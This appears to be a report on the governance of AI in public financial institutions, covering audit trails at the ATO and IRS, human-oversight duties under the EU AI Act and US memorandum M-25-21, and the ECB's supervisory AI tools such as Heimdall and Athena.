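| Model versions | The code, data, settings and outside software in use on each date, with reasons for major choices | The ATO kept old code but not always the reasons for the weights |
| Test results | Error rates, differences between groups and comparisons with random selection, before and after launch | The IRS put work on its process for validating models on hold |
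| Logs | What went into the tool, what came out, who saw it and what happened next | The ATO knew of six breaches of its generative AI policy, and staff had reported all six themselves |
| Override data | The original output, the official's decision, the reason for any change and the result of any appeal | The ATO's strike rates did not show whether officials caught the models' mistakes |

With this evidence, an auditor can follow one case from beginning to end. For example, a model might flag a nurse's travel expenses, and an official might reject her claim. The auditor uses the inventory to identify the tool and reruns the version that flagged her claim on her original data. The test results show that the model often makes mistakes about people who work at several hospitals. The logs show that the official had her file open for 40 seconds, and the override data show that the official accepted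 all 212 flags that month. The auditor can then ask the tool's owner why officials were not warned about the errors, and the manager how anyone could check a claim in 40 seconds.

If any of these records is missing, the investigation may stop early, and the official might get the blame for a fault the developers already knew about.

Keeping all this information creates a privacy problem. The ATO told the ANAO that it had to balance the ability to reproduce old results against the duty not to keep data it no longer needs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record of each case until the time for appeals has passed, and then only a protected sample for audits. Institutions should decide what to keep, and for how long, before they launch a tool, because they cannot recover deleted data when a dispute begins.

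### Secret rules and open audits

A tax authority has a good reason to hide some of its selection rules. Suppose it checks every expenses claim above £50,000 and 2% of smaller claims at random. A fraudster who knows the threshold can claim £49,000 and save £10,000 in tax. If a check always uncovers the fraud, and the fraudster must then repay the tax and a £10,000 penalty, the expected gain is:

0.98 × £10,000 − 0.02 × £10,000 = £9,600

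The authority would have to check half of all smaller claims to remove the incentive, so random checks at realistic rates cannot make up for a leaked threshold.

This argument does not justify hiding everything about a model, because some facts are much more useful to a fraudster than others.

| Information | Help to a fraudster | Who should normally receive it |
|---|---|---|
| That the authority uses AI, for which task and under whose responsibility | Very little | Everyone |
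| Error rates, differences between groups and how often officials override the tool | Usually little | Everyone, ideally after an independent check |
| The facts in a return that led to a check | Some | The taxpayer concerned |
| Thresholds, weights and code | A great deal | Auditors and, when a case requires it, courts |

HMRC refused to release even the information in the first row. The ATO let the ANAO publish the names and purposes of 14 models, including one used to look for hidden income in small businesses. The ATO's disclosure makes it harder to argue that merely confirming the use of AI would endanger tax collection, although it does not prove that publication was harmless.

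Auditors and courts can already examine secret material without publishing it. GAO analysed all 126 AI uses on the IRS's internal list, 65 of which the IRS could withhold from the public because they were sensitive or exempt as research. GAO (2026) describes 57 of the others in a public supplement. TIGTA removed restricted passages from its 2025 report before releasing it. In Elsbury's case, the tribunal read HMRC's confidential arguments in closed papers, gave him a short summary of them and put its detailed response in a confidential annex.

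The public then has to trust an auditor's judgement about evidence it cannot see. That trust is more reasonable if the auditor chooses which files to test and publishes the method, the error rates and the general reason for each omission. A parliamentary committee could receive the full report in private, and the authority could publish old thresholds once they no longer help anyone evade tax. Auditors also need enough technical skill to understand what they receive. Their legal access varies and is often narrower for a central bank's monetary policy.

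A company that receives a confusing letter from HMRC still needs the reasons for the decision on its own claim, even if a confidential audit goes well.

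## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and US federal rules

Auditors in Australia and the United States found that tax authorities were using AI models before completing the tests and records needed to check them. The EU's AI Act and a White House memorandum, M-25-21, require many of these safeguards, but only for uses classed as "high-risk" or "high-impact". Neither names the selection of taxpayers for audit, although this is one of the main ways tax authorities use AI.

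### The delayed start of the EU rules

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses that matter most to public financial institutions. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. This is separate from the Commission's unfinished proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR.

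The European Parliament endorsed the delay on 16 June 2026, and the member states adopted it on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), six days before the old deadline. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

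Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows an official EU standard, which gives developers more concrete guidance than the Act itself. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, so agencies still have no official standard for what counts as adequate human oversight.

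Systems already in use may have even longer. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply.

### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or that public authorities use to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. It also includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, so a public lender's scoring model is high-risk if it scores individuals but not if it scores only companies.

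The exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to the entry on creditworthiness, so a benefits agency cannot rely on it simply by describing its eligibility model as a fraud tool. A developer can also argue that a listed system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. A model that scores claimants by their income and family circumstances would be profiling them.

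Many of the Act's rules on law enforcement apply to systems that profile people during criminal investigations. According to the preamble, systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement systems. Neither do systems meant for administrative work under anti-money-laundering law by financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspicious transactions.

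This distinction can be hard to apply. A tax office may select a return for an ordinary check, find false invoices and pass the file to criminal investigators. If the investigators receive only the invoices, the selection model probably remains an administrative tool. If they also use its scores to decide whom to investigate, the model starts to look like a law enforcement system.

### What the EU would require for one benefit claim

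Suppose a benefits agency builds a model that estimates whether people qualify for housing benefit. The model gives Marek's claim a high risk score, and an official refuses the claim. Because the agency built the model for its own use, it has the duties of both a "provider", which develops a system, and a "deployer", which uses one.

Under Article 12, the model must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help staff identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It sets none for a benefits model, so the logs could include Marek's score but not which documents the official opened.

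Article 14 deals with human oversight. The agency must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit the risks and the setting. The official must be able to:

- understand what the model can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the score correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the model at all
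- interrupt the system safely.

Article 14's duty about automation bias is unusual because lawmakers wrote a psychological finding into the law. But the official only has to be able to remain aware of the bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still be influenced by it. An hour of training on overreliance might satisfy this duty without changing any decisions.

Article 26 requires the agency, as a user, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not list time, though "support" could reasonably include it. The Dutch data protection authority explicitly warned that time pressure can make human intervention meaningless.

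The agency must also tell Marek that it is using a high-risk system to help decide his claim. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides differently. Six months is short for a public authority, given that the childcare benefits affair took years to come to light. If Marek learns a year later that the model misread his tenancy agreement, the logs may already be gone.

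Article 27 requires the agency to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who may be affected, how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The agency must then notify the authority that enforces the Act. The agency has to describe its oversight, but Article 27 does not require it to test whether officials notice wrong scores.

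Article 86 gives Marek a right to a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike GDPR Article 22, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so Marek could ask for an explanation even if an official had carefully reviewed his claim. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

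The starting date for Article 86 is less clear than the others. The delay that Cuatrecasas describes covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so one could argue that the right has existed since August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency would be unwise to wait, since Marek may already have a right to reasons under national administrative law.

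### Who supervises the ECB's use of AI

The AI Act also covers EU institutions, including the European Central Bank (ECB). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which already checks how these institutions handle personal data, enforces the Act against them. It can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches.

This is separate from oversight of the AI that banks use in their financial services, which is usually the job of national financial supervisors. They pass relevant findings about banks to the ECB. Most of the ECB's supervisory work concerns banks rather than individuals, so much of the AI it uses for that work is unlikely to be high-risk. A tool that ranked applicants for ECB jobs would be high-risk, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses.

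### The US memorandum

The US rules started earlier and have a weaker legal status. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and covers independent regulators, including the Federal Reserve Board.

Under US federal rules, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, safety and access to credit, government services and other programs. The definition covers effects on an "entity" as well as a person, so it can protect companies that fall outside the EU's rules on creditworthiness and benefits.

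OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. Those most relevant to public finance are deciding on benefits and government loans, setting penalties connected with benefits, and detecting fraudulent use of government services. The list also includes risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

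Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI. They must safely stop any such use that does not comply. Before deployment, staff must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world results and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. The signature gives an auditor a named person to question, much as Thompson proposed for government failures.

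After deployment, the agency must monitor the AI, train its users and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The agency must also let users and the public give feedback.

A small, short pilot is exempt from these practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves it, although the agency must still follow them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, justify it publicly and recertify it each year.

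Memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. If an American in Marek's position never gets the human review the memorandum describes, he cannot sue on that basis alone and would need another law, such as the one governing his benefit. In the EU, Marek can rely on Article 86 itself once it applies.

M-25-21 remains in force, but in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. The Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, updated on 30 October, still cites M-25-21.

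### What financial agencies classify as high-impact

Agencies must publish both inventories of their AI and plans for complying with the memorandum. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* describes 38 individual uses at the Board in Washington, all of which the Board classified as "not high-impact".

Two of these models sort banks by risk. One, in use since October 2023, helps determine how intensively to examine community banks. The other predicts which banks may run into serious trouble and puts them in high-, moderate- and low-risk tiers for review. The Board lists the second as a pilot that began in October 2019. A six-year pilot would be difficult to reconcile with the exemption for pilots of limited duration if the Board ever classified the model as high-impact.

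The Board has a reasonable case for its classification. Closer examination takes a bank time and money but does not in itself restrict its licence, and examiners still reach their own conclusions. A low score may have more serious consequences if it leads examiners to spend less time at a bank that is about to fail. The inventory's justification column reads "n/a" for both classifications. OMB requires a written explanation only when an agency decides that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, so the Board did not have to provide one.

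The inventory also gives little detail about everyday use of language models. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can report common uses on a standard list, but must still report high-impact uses individually. The Federal Reserve Board's list has one line for writing first drafts with AI and another for summarising long reports, each with between 1,001 and 5,000 licences or users. Outsiders cannot tell from these entries whether staff use the tools for newsletters or for memos about a bank's weaknesses.

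Under the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, staff classify each AI use by asking first whether it is only experimental, then whether it matches the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and finally whether it meets the general definition of high-impact. The chief AI officer must approve any high-impact use. The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, has added no criteria to OMB's definition, according to its plan.

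The Treasury's AI inventory, published in January 2026, lists 129 uses, up from 54 a year earlier. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that 61 belong to the IRS and 26 to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator within the Treasury. The only high-impact IRS use that FedScoop identifies is a tool, not yet deployed, that checks computer code for security and compliance problems. The inventory also includes a tool that combines several models' outputs to flag possible fraud, which a person then reviews.

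Searches for "enforcement" and "collections" in the IRS entries of the public AI inventory found nothing. Yet the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, citing GAO, notes that many of the agency's enforcement uses of AI involve audits. The entries may use other words, or the IRS may have withheld some because they are sensitive. Either way, a taxpayer will struggle to learn from the inventory whether AI helps choose people for audit. The advocacy group asks the government to explain more clearly how it decides which uses are high-impact.

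Under the Treasury's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), bureaus such as the IRS first assess whether an AI use is high-impact. A department-wide board checks the result and can reclassify the use. The Treasury does not expect to need any waivers. This may reflect confidence in its safeguards, but an agency that classifies very few uses as high-impact would also need few waivers.

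The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, named no individual AI uses in its plan. Each division records uses that might be high-impact, and the chief AI officer consults colleagues before classifying them. The FDIC (2025) promised human oversight for high-impact uses, but on appeals it committed only to "consider whether and how to develop remedies".

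### How human review can remove the safeguards

OMB says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But agencies could use the phrase "a principal basis" in its definition to argue that human review keeps a tool from being high-impact.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, made such an argument in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's view that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM added that having a person present isn't enough, because the review itself must justify the decision.

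Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being classified as high-impact. Such a tool is then not subject to the testing and monitoring that might reveal its influence. OPM's advice is about hiring, but a tax authority could apply the same reasoning to a model that recommends penalties.

This reasoning depends on how independent the review is, and the agency can decide that it is independent without testing it. An official who reads the recommendation first and then looks for evidence to support it may write a good justification that they would never have written without the AI. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice looked at how banks used a score in practice. An agency applying OPM's advice should likewise compare decisions made with and without the AI before concluding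 that the AI's output is not a principal basis for them.

### A model that ranks taxpayers for audit

The IRS uses machine learning to identify high-risk returns for audit, including those of wealthy individuals and large partnerships, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025). Suppose a tax authority uses a similar model, trained on past audits, to rank 100,000 self-employed people, and auditors open files on the top 2,000.

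Under the EU AI Act, the model is an AI system but probably not a high-risk one. It does not assess creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits, and an ordinary tax audit is an administrative procedure. Articles 12, 14, 26, 27 and 86 therefore do not apply. Taxpayers still have rights under the GDPR and tax law, and the authority can keep logs and train its auditors voluntarily.

In the US, audit selection is not on the presumed list either, so the authority must apply the general definition. It is as debatable here as under GDPR Article 22 whether selection for audit has a significant effect. The taxpayer's case is stronger if nobody reviews the ranking before the authority sends its letters, because the ranking is then clearly a principal basis for the audit. But OMB lets the agency decide whether the definition is met, and the memorandum gives the taxpayer no right to challenge that decision.

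Small changes to the model or its use can change the answer:

| System | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks self-employed people for ordinary tax audits | Probably not high-risk | Agency decides under the general definition |
| Ranks companies for ordinary tax audits | Not high-risk | Agency decides; the definition can cover companies |
| Ranks benefit claims by likely ineligibility | Probably high-risk | Presumed high-impact if a principal basis for the decision |
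| Helps criminal investigators profile individual tax suspects | Probably high-risk | Presumed high-impact if a principal basis for the investigators' action |
| Applies only fixed rules written by staff | Generally not AI | Not AI |

Neither set of rules generally covers the last system. Robodebt and many of the Dutch tax authority's selection rules would probably have fallen outside both. This makes some sense in a law about AI, since other laws already govern official decisions, but a false debt does the same harm to the person who receives it when the software behind it is simple.

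### Oversight without a measure of success

The main criticism of both sets of rules is that they require human oversight without specifying how well it must work. Article 14 calls for effective oversight and M-25-21 for "suitable" oversight, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or explicitly requires an agency to measure that share. Experiments with officials and professionals give good reason to doubt that training and formal authority are enough to make oversight effective.

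Suppose two benefits agencies each use a model that gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong. Both train their officials, let them override the model and keep logs. Officials catch 50 of the errors at the first agency and 350 at the second. The first agency leaves three times as many errors in place (450 against 150), but its paperwork could look just as good.

M-25-21 comes somewhat closer to requiring a real test, because agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it for harmful effects afterwards. An agency could include its officials in the testing and monitoring and measure the final decisions as well as the model's outputs, but it could also test only the model. The impact assessment must support the expected benefits with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written description without metrics may be enough.

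There is a good case for flexible standards, though. A required catch rate of 80% might be too low for a model that stops people's benefits and needlessly high for one that sorts incoming mail. Managers might also meet it by planting obvious errors in the test files. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once, so human approval of each action would be impractical. Lawmakers also could not have set a sensible number in the 2024 AI Act for language models that did not yet exist.

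Stricter rules would add to costs that some lawyers already find excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave more time to comply without fixing this. A small tax office might respond to more duties by keeping an old, untested set of decision rules because it does not count as AI.

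These are strong objections to a single pass mark, but weaker ones to a duty to measure how well officials catch errors. A law could let each institution choose a test that suits its work and require it to report the results to its supervisor or auditor. The first benefits agency would have to explain why its officials miss nine errors in ten. Europe's standards bodies could include such a test in the standards they are still writing, which would be easier to revise than the Act. US agencies could add it to their impact assessments without waiting for OMB to change the memorandum.

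## AI tools in the ECB's banking supervision

Few of the ECB's supervisory tools are likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Its staff therefore work mainly under safeguards the ECB has chosen itself and general EU law on how it must reach and explain its decisions.

In January 2025, the ECB directly supervised 113 banking groups, each overseen by a team of ECB and national staff. Its annual report on supervision records 2,549 decisions about individual institutions in 2025 (ECB, 2026). Almost half concerned whether someone was suitable to help run a bank.

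### What the tools do

*Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025), a speech given in Lisbon, describes six of the tools. Pedro Machado is one of the ECB's representatives on its Supervisory Board, which drafts supervisory decisions. The last column of the table is inferred from his descriptions.

| Tool | What it does | How it could affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | Brings supervisory data together in one store | Supplies the figures for an assessment |
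| Athena | Searches and summarises millions of pages, with visible sources | Influences which documents a supervisor reads |
| Delphi | Shows market indicators and social media information on a dashboard of emerging risks | Prompts a supervisor to look at a bank, or not to |
| Medusa | Searches and analyses supervisors' findings and the measures that follow them | Influences how supervisors treat a similar problem |
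| Heimdall | Reads and translates questionnaires about candidates for senior bank posts, and highlights passages | Draws attention to possible problems with a named person |
| Navi | Draws ownership and funding links across banking groups | Shows where one bank's trouble might spread |

Heimdall is the tool most closely tied to a decision because its output concerns one person and one pending approval. Delphi is further removed from decisions but may matter more than that suggests, because a supervisor who sees no warning signs on its dashboard may have no reason to call a bank whose depositors are withdrawing their money.

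In 2023 Athena was mainly a search engine with translation and text recognition, and the ECB was still planning to add summaries by large language models, according to an ECB newsletter (2023). By the end of 2025 the ECB had added the language models, and supervisors could use AI assistants to query data and review documents. The programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026), held in September, advertised Athena assistants as "purpose-built agents for every supervisory task".

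That title leaves open what the agents may do without a supervisor's approval. An agent that finds five relevant pages and quotes them differs little from the old search engine, but one that chooses the documents, compares them with the rules and drafts a finding has done much of an analyst's job, even if the analyst still signs the finding.

At the conference, ECB staff also presented a "cockpit" that puts supervisory applications and dashboards on one platform. Machado had said it would include AI assistants and "explainable flags". This should save supervisors a lot of searching, but it could also make them less likely to open the original document if the flag and the summary are already on the screen.

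Other authorities are working on similar tools. The Finnish financial supervisor presented an agentic tool for navigating regulation, and Austria's central bank showed one that speeds up committee work.

### A director's questionnaire

Suppose a large Finnish bank appoints Katri, a lawyer, to its board. The ECB must check whether she is "fit and proper" for the post. *Fit and proper procedures* (2024), the ECB's public record of how it handles personal data in these cases, lists the five criteria it applies: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, the time the person can give to the bank, and whether the board as a whole would be suitable.

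Katri answers the questionnaire in Finnish. She mentions that police once investigated a company she ran and dropped the case in 2019. In an annex, she lists four other boards she sits on.

Staff have used Heimdall for such questionnaires since June 2022. Malay Mail (2022) reported at the tool's launch that it read text using predefined rules and that the ECB expected it to reduce human error. But it can also introduce errors. For example, it might highlight the police investigation but not the sentence saying the case was dropped, and highlight nothing in the annex.

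The ECB's fit and proper division assesses Katri together with the bank's supervisory team and the national authority. An official who reads the whole page will see that police dropped the case, and one who reads only the highlighted passage can still ask her about it. The missing board seats are harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to them. The seats matter because time commitment was among the most common concerns about candidates in 2025.

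ECB managers may then approve straightforward cases under powers delegated by the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body. In other cases, the Supervisory Board sends the Governing Council a draft decision, which is adopted unless the Council objects within a set time. A refusal would normally take this longer route.

| Stage | Who acts | What Katri and the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
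| Assessment | Fit and proper division, supervisory team and national authority | Supply documents and answer questions |
| Draft of an unfavourable decision | ECB staff and Supervisory Board | Use the right to be heard, normally within two weeks, and ask for access to the file |
| Adoption | A senior manager, or the Governing Council if it does not object | Read the statement of reasons |
| Internal review | Administrative Board of Review | Ask for a review within one month |
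| Court | General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law | Sue, normally within two months |

In 2025 managers adopted 1,395 supervisory decisions, and the Governing Council adopted 1,154, about 22 a week, by not objecting. The Supervisory Board took most of its decisions in writing, normally with at least five working days to consider them. If the draft on Katri left out how the police case ended, the Board's members would be unlikely to notice, because they would be reading the draft, not her questionnaire. The ECB's data protection record lists members of the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council as recipients of candidates' personal data only "in specific circumstances".

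### What the right to be heard can and cannot correct

The right to be heard is likely to correct the mistake about the police case. The ECB may base a decision only on objections that the people concerned have been able to answer, so Katri could send proof that the case was closed.

Access to the file is less useful to her for finding out what the software did. She can ask for the documents about her, but the ECB can withhold internal documents, which would probably include a copy of the questionnaire with Heimdall's highlights. This matters little if the draft states the objection clearly, but more if she suspects that staff ignored the favourable parts of her answers, since the highlights would be good evidence of what they looked at.

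These rights do not protect against the mistake about the board seats. Katri and the bank both want an approval, so neither will complain that the ECB overlooked a reason to refuse it. The bank's depositors might have reason to complain about the mistake, but they would not know about it. The ECB depends on its own checks to catch errors of this kind.

Many cases also end before anyone can appeal. When the ECB signals that it intends to refuse a candidate, banks tend to withdraw the application, which happened 30 times in 2025. There is then usually no final decision or statement of reasons for a court to review. The bank may have good reason to withdraw, since the ECB's concerns may be justified and a public dispute with its supervisor is unattractive. But if a misread document contributed to those concerns, the mistake might never come to light.

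The ECB had concerns in 40.85% of its assessments in 2025, while 9.15% of decisions carried a condition, an obligation or a recommendation. Informal exchanges seem to settle most of the other concerns. Software that influences which concerns staff raise can therefore affect candidates well before the formal safeguards begin.

The ECB plans to keep most fit and proper files for seven years after the decision, and for ten years if the decision was a refusal or imposed conditions the bank had not agreed to. This gives a later investigator a fairly long time to consult them. An auditor would also need a record of what Heimdall highlighted to tell whether the tool contributed to staff missing Katri's four board seats.

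Heimdall highlights text and does not score candidates. If the ECB added a suitability score and staff nearly always followed it, the score itself could count as an automated decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. The data protection rules for EU institutions contain a prohibition on such decisions very similar to the GDPR's.

### The Crédit Agricole fines

If Katri or her bank challenged the decision in court, the judges would examine the reasons given in it. A case brought by the French banking group Crédit Agricole has already tested how specific the ECB's reasons must be. In 2018 the ECB fined three of the group's companies a total of €4.8 million for counting newly issued shares as top-quality capital without first getting permission.

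In July 2020 the EU's General Court largely accepted that the companies had broken the rule, but annulled all three fines. The ECB had cited factors such as the seriousness and duration of the breaches, but had not explained its method well enough for the companies to understand how these factors led to the amounts, or for the Court to check the amounts. An explanation that an authority first gives in court generally comes too late, because the recipient needs it to decide whether to sue.

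Suppose the ECB fines a bank €2.25 million and uses a language model to draft the reasons. The draft reads, "The fine is proportionate to the seriousness and duration of the breach and to the size of the bank." This sounds official and could be true, but it doesn't explain to the bank why the fine is €2.25 million and not €1 million.

A better draft would give the steps. With invented figures and a simpler method than a real one, the ECB might start from €2 million for a serious breach by a bank of this size. It then adds 25% because the breach lasted more than a year, which makes €2.5 million, and takes off 10% because the bank reported the breach itself:

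€2,000,000 × 1.25 × 0.90 = €2,250,000

The bank can now argue that the breach lasted only ten months, and a court can check whether the ECB treated the bank's own report fairly.

A language model drafting a letter could invent plausible steps for a calculation that staff have already made, as it could in a refusal letter for a benefit claim, so staff should record the calculation before they ask for a draft. This is a practical concern because the ECB representative Machado has mentioned tools that propose a paragraph for a letter. In 2025 the ECB imposed five fines totalling €8.585 million for breaches of EU law.

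The ruling is a limited guide to other decisions. A fine is a punishment whose size the ECB chooses, so it needs more explanation than the approval of a director whom nobody objects to. Also, if a court annuls a decision because the ECB gave poor reasons for it, the ECB can adopt a new decision with better ones.

The Administrative Board of Review, whose members are independent of the ECB, can find such weaknesses without a court case. Its opinions do not bind the ECB. It completed 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025. In ten of them, nine from before 2020, it proposed amending the decision or improving its reasoning. In all five of its 2025 opinions, it proposed replacing the decision with an identical one. This may mean the ECB now explains its decisions better, but five cases are very few, and none concerned a fit and proper assessment.

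### Machado's five risks

Machado named five risks of using AI in supervision and described what the ECB does about each.

| Risk | The ECB's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Fluent, confident answers that are wrong | Tools rely on authoritative sources, with the evidence one click away, and people judge any material output that affects a bank |
| Staff who accept AI output and lose the ability to challenge it | Training, communities of developers, safe places to experiment and a culture of mutual challenge |
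| Outputs that nobody can explain | The reasoning behind a flag or a draft must always be available |
| Cyberattacks and operational failures | Better security, monitoring and response to incidents |
| AI-written documents from banks that supervisors then review with AI | Samples of raw data, comparison with independent indicators and suspicion of anything too neat |

The ECB also requires an internal operational risk assessment for every AI use, including prototypes. These descriptions of the safeguards come from the ECB itself, and neither the speech nor the annual report's account of the tools includes results from testing the safeguards.

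The link to the evidence is probably the most useful safeguard against wrong answers, but it leads only to what the tool found. If a bank's board discussed a cyberattack in a document that Athena did not retrieve, Athena could wrongly report that the board never discussed it, and checking the links might not reveal the error.

Machado's promise about explanations is harder to keep. The ECB can show which page a language model's summary came from, but not why the model included one paragraph and left out the next. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, points out more generally that people can have plenty of information about a model and still not understand how it turns inputs into outputs. The ECB can realistically be expected to show Athena's sources,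 but probably not to explain the tool's reasoning in full.

The problem of AI reviewing AI is becoming more pressing. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November, more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI. The ECB had asked all of them to submit plans by the end of October for dealing with the risks of the most advanced AI models, and its staff are now assessing the plans. If a bank's staff generated their plan with a language model and a supervisor read only an AI summary of it, neither might learn whether the bank had updated its servers. Under Machado's approach, the supervisor would ask for a sample of the update records.

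ECB Watch's *AI Principles*, an outside commentary on the speech, points out that the list omits bias and raises the question of whether bias is irrelevant to the ECB's tools. It seems relevant to at least Heimdall, which translates questionnaires, because machine translation tends to work better for widely used languages. If Heimdall missed more in Finnish than in French, it would unintentionally lead to different treatment for candidates from the two countries. Staff could also come across sensitive facts about health or political opinions in a CV. The ECB does not ask for these facts or use them in its assessments, but it would still be worth checking whether Heimdall highlights them.

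### What outsiders can check

There is little outside evidence about the tools. ECB Watch says the ECB takes the technology seriously and invests heavily in it, but reports that banks complain in private about mistakes, awkward interfaces and slow decisions. These complaints concern the ECB's systems in general, and banks have their own reasons to complain about their supervisor.

Processing times are one of the few published measures. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) reports that the average time for a fit and proper assessment fell from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024, and attributes the improvement to digital tools and a faster decision procedure. In 2025 the average rose to 113 days, which the annual report compares with the 2023 figure but not with the 2024 one.

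| Year | Fit and proper cases notified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,573 | 109 days |
| 2024 | 1,557 | 97 days |
| 2025 | 1,672 | 113 days |

The figures are too crude to show whether Heimdall contributed to the fall or the rise. Staff had already been using it for more than a year when 2024 began, so it cannot easily explain either change. The number of cases also dropped sharply in 2024, mainly because Italy stopped requiring a new assessment for most reappointments. Having fewer cases could have let staff work faster, while the loss of simple reappointments could have raised the average time per case.

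Speed is also a poor measure of quality, which the ECB's Machado described as the main gain, ahead of time savings. These figures show how many days an assessment took, but not whether staff now miss fewer unsuitable directors.

### Do supervisors meet the standards they set for banks?

The ECB expects a good deal from banks that use AI. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026) told an industry audience that banks still needed clearer accountability for AI-driven decisions, better oversight by senior managers, and proper challenge from risk managers, compliance staff and internal auditors. He criticised banks that split responsibility between IT, data scientists and business departments. He argued that a bank does not truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms useful for a decision.

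The FSB's consultation, published on 10 June 2026 and open for comments until 22 July, covers in more detail how human oversight can fail. It contains 12 practices for financial institutions, which can choose those that suit them. The FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard or address them to supervisors.

The FSB treats a human in the loop as one of several forms of oversight. Others include stepping in when the system's confidence in its answer is low, setting limits on an autonomous agent in advance, and letting customers contest a result. Whatever the form, the people responsible need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The FSB warns against nominal oversight and suggests that institutions reward careful review, record when staff override the AI and assess whether reviewers are effective. For AI agents, it recommends investigating reviewers who approve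 every recommendation unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping.

These suggestions come closer to measuring oversight than the AI Act does. They also make an awkward checklist for a supervisor.

| Question | What the ECB or the FSB asks of banks | What the ECB has said about its own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the AI? | Clear accountability, without fragmented ownership | Clear accountability is one of its principles |
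| Can people explain the output? | Decision-makers, risk managers and auditors must understand what drives it | Evidence and reasoning must be available |
| Who challenges its use? | Risk management, compliance and internal audit | Every use needs a risk assessment, and Internal Audit can get access to Heimdall |
| Does human review work? | Study overrides and constant approvals | Training and a culture of challenge |
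| How dependent is it on suppliers? | Manage concentration, lock-in and exit | IBM and Amazon's cloud service process data for Heimdall |

The ECB appears to follow its own advice on risk assessment. Its requirement to assess even prototypes is stricter than the US rules, which exempt some pilots from their minimum practices.

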